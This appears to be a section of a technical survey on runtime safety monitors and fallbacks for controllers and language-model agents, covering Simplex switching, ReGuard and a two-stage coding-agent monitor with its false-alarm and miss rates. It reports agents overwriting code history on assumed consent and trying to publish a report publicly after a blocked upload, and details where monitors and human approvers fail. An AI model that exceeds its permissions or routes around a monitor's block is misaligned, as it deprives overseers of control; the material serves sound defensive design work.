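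As long as the rule for switching to the fallback works at every step, the rule for switching back doesn't affect safety, so designers can choose it for convenience. Damare and colleagues return control to the main controller when $h$ is large enough to stay positive for several more steps at its current rate of change. Phan and colleagues return control either when simulating the main controller for a number of steps doesn't trigger another switch, or when the state is far enough from the boundary. They found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference. They also retrain the main controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control, so that it is less likely to repeat its mistake.

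Raising the threshold for leaving can reduce needless switching very quickly. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems*, compare the commands of the main controller and the fallback. If they differ by at least $M$, the fallback takes over for $t$ steps. When the main controller is in fact stable, and $M$ is large enough, the probability that the fallback is in control at any given step is at most

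$$K\,t\,e^{-aM^2},$$

where $K$ and $a$ depend on the system. Doubling $M$ raises the exponential factor to the fourth power, so a factor of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 100 million. The disadvantage is that a bad main controller can do more before the fallback takes over. Lu and Mo's bound on the long-run cost in that case has a term proportional to $M^2$, which quadruples.

This result assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise, which makes large errors extremely rare. Language-model monitors may make large errors more often. If a monitor occasionally gives a harmless command a score of 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 won't prevent that false alarm. Learned risk estimates can also be consistently too high, as when ProbGuard flagged every safe drive at one of its stricter settings.

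A monitor can also have two risk limits for a different reason. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* requires the monitor to raise an alarm if the risk is above an upper limit and not to raise one if it is below a lower limit. Between the limits, either verdict is correct. The paper's example is a car whose sensor recognises dry roads but can't distinguish ice from being off the road. After one dry reading and one icy one, the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After a second icy reading, it is 59%. If the limits are 20% and 40%, the simple rule "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row" meets them for these readings.

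The zone between the limits lets the designer use a simpler monitor, but it prevents chattering only if the monitor also stores its last verdict and repeats it while the risk is in the zone.

### What a language-model agent can fall back on

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex switch for physical systems that contain large pretrained models, with a verified controller as the fallback. An agent that edits files or pays invoices usually has no such controller, and halting it can do harm. For example, if the monitor halts a file-editing agent after it has moved 30 of 50 related files, the people who use those files may find that nothing works.

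Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that a monitor for agents should learn when to step in and what to do next as a single problem. They define the value of a state $s$ as the smallest safety margin $\ell$ that the system will reach if it follows the best possible policy from there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

If $V$ is negative, a violation is unavoidable. ReGuard is a small language model trained in simulation to estimate this value for each possible action. If the agent's proposed action has a value of zero or less, ReGuard replaces it with the action with the highest value.

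One test of ReGuard used a shopping cart with seven items costing \$469.89. The agent had a budget of \$50 and could remove only five items before checkout. An agent based on a small Llama model first removed items costing \$68.50, \$23.95 and \$14.47. Every removal brought the total closer to the budget, but the third made success impossible, because the two cheapest items left cost \$50.99 together. After five removals, the total was \$118.98. A monitor that checked only whether the next removal would increase the total would not have flagged any of them. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, an older and much larger model. Three small Llama models met it from four or five.

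In a driving test, a language model steered around obstacles using a text description of the road. When ReGuard chose every action, 77.3% of drives reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7% of drives, and a controller that received the exact state succeeded in 85.2%.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a monitor that predicted whether the next action would cause a crash. When that monitor could only stop the car, it had the lowest failure rate of all, but only because stopping the car ended the simulation. It didn't increase the number of drives that reached the goal. Adding a good recovery policy hardly improved the results, because the monitor raised alarms too late for the policy to avoid a crash.

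These results support training the monitor and the fallback together, but they are much weaker than a Simplex guarantee. ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well its fallback could recover. It also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of actions, and many agents' tasks have no such simulator.

If the monitor can only give advice, its success also depends on who receives it. In another driving test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by a language model, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

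For an agent that works with files and services, the designer can choose among several simpler fallbacks.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the next command | Nothing is half finished | Other work may depend on it |
| Refuse the command and let the agent continue | A safer route exists | The agent may choose a worse route |
| Restore a saved copy | All effects are inside the copied system | It can't recall an email or a payment |
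| Ask a person | Someone is available and paying attention | Frequent requests make people careless |

The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex suggests a way to handle multi-step operations. Before the file agent starts moving 50 files, the system could save a tested procedure that either completes the move or reverses it. The monitor would let the agent proceed only while that procedure still works, and would run the procedure instead of halting halfway. This is harder when other people are changing the same files, because reversing the move might overwrite their work.

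### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger monitor

When a score is near its cut-off, running the same monitor again can reduce the noise in its verdict but not its bias. A stronger monitor can reconsider the case instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, deployed for a coding agent. Simple rules first approve actions such as reading files and making edits inside the project. A language model checks everything else in two stages. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same evidence in the second stage, this time reasoning before it answers.

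The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed. It cleared 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions it received. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases. If 17% means nine of the 52, the true rate could be from 8% to 30%.

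If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for every additional miss. Under the expected-cost rule, this exchange is worthwhile if a miss is less than 780 times as harmful as a false alarm, ignoring the cost of running the second stage. That is plausible for a coding error that someone can reverse, but not for the loss of a production database. Anthropic still recommends that a person review changes to critical systems.

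The second stage doesn't resolve every kind of doubt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the change's history.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. False alarms therefore do little harm, since most require only one more attempt. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false refusals after about 5,000 checked actions on average. But letting the agent continue returns control to the policy that proposed the dangerous action. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report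 on a public website instead. The monitor therefore has to check each new attempt as carefully as the first.

A person is often the last fallback, but not necessarily a reliable one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. At some point, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

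The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Their results also concern routine requests, and people might examine a rare warning more closely. In normal use, people reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve.

If a person's attention declines as requests increase, the quality of this fallback depends on the switching threshold. In the expected-cost rule, $q$ is the probability that the harm happens even after the monitor switches. If a lower threshold sends the person more cases and makes them less careful, $q$ rises for every case, including the most dangerous ones. A designer who wants more caution may do better to add an automated check before the person than to lower the threshold.

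The designer can forbid some actions outright instead of setting a threshold for them. In Anthropic's system, the monitor is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who still wants to go ahead has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode. The file agent's designer could likewise forbid every permanent deletion outside the folder, even when the monitor estimates the risk at nearly zero.
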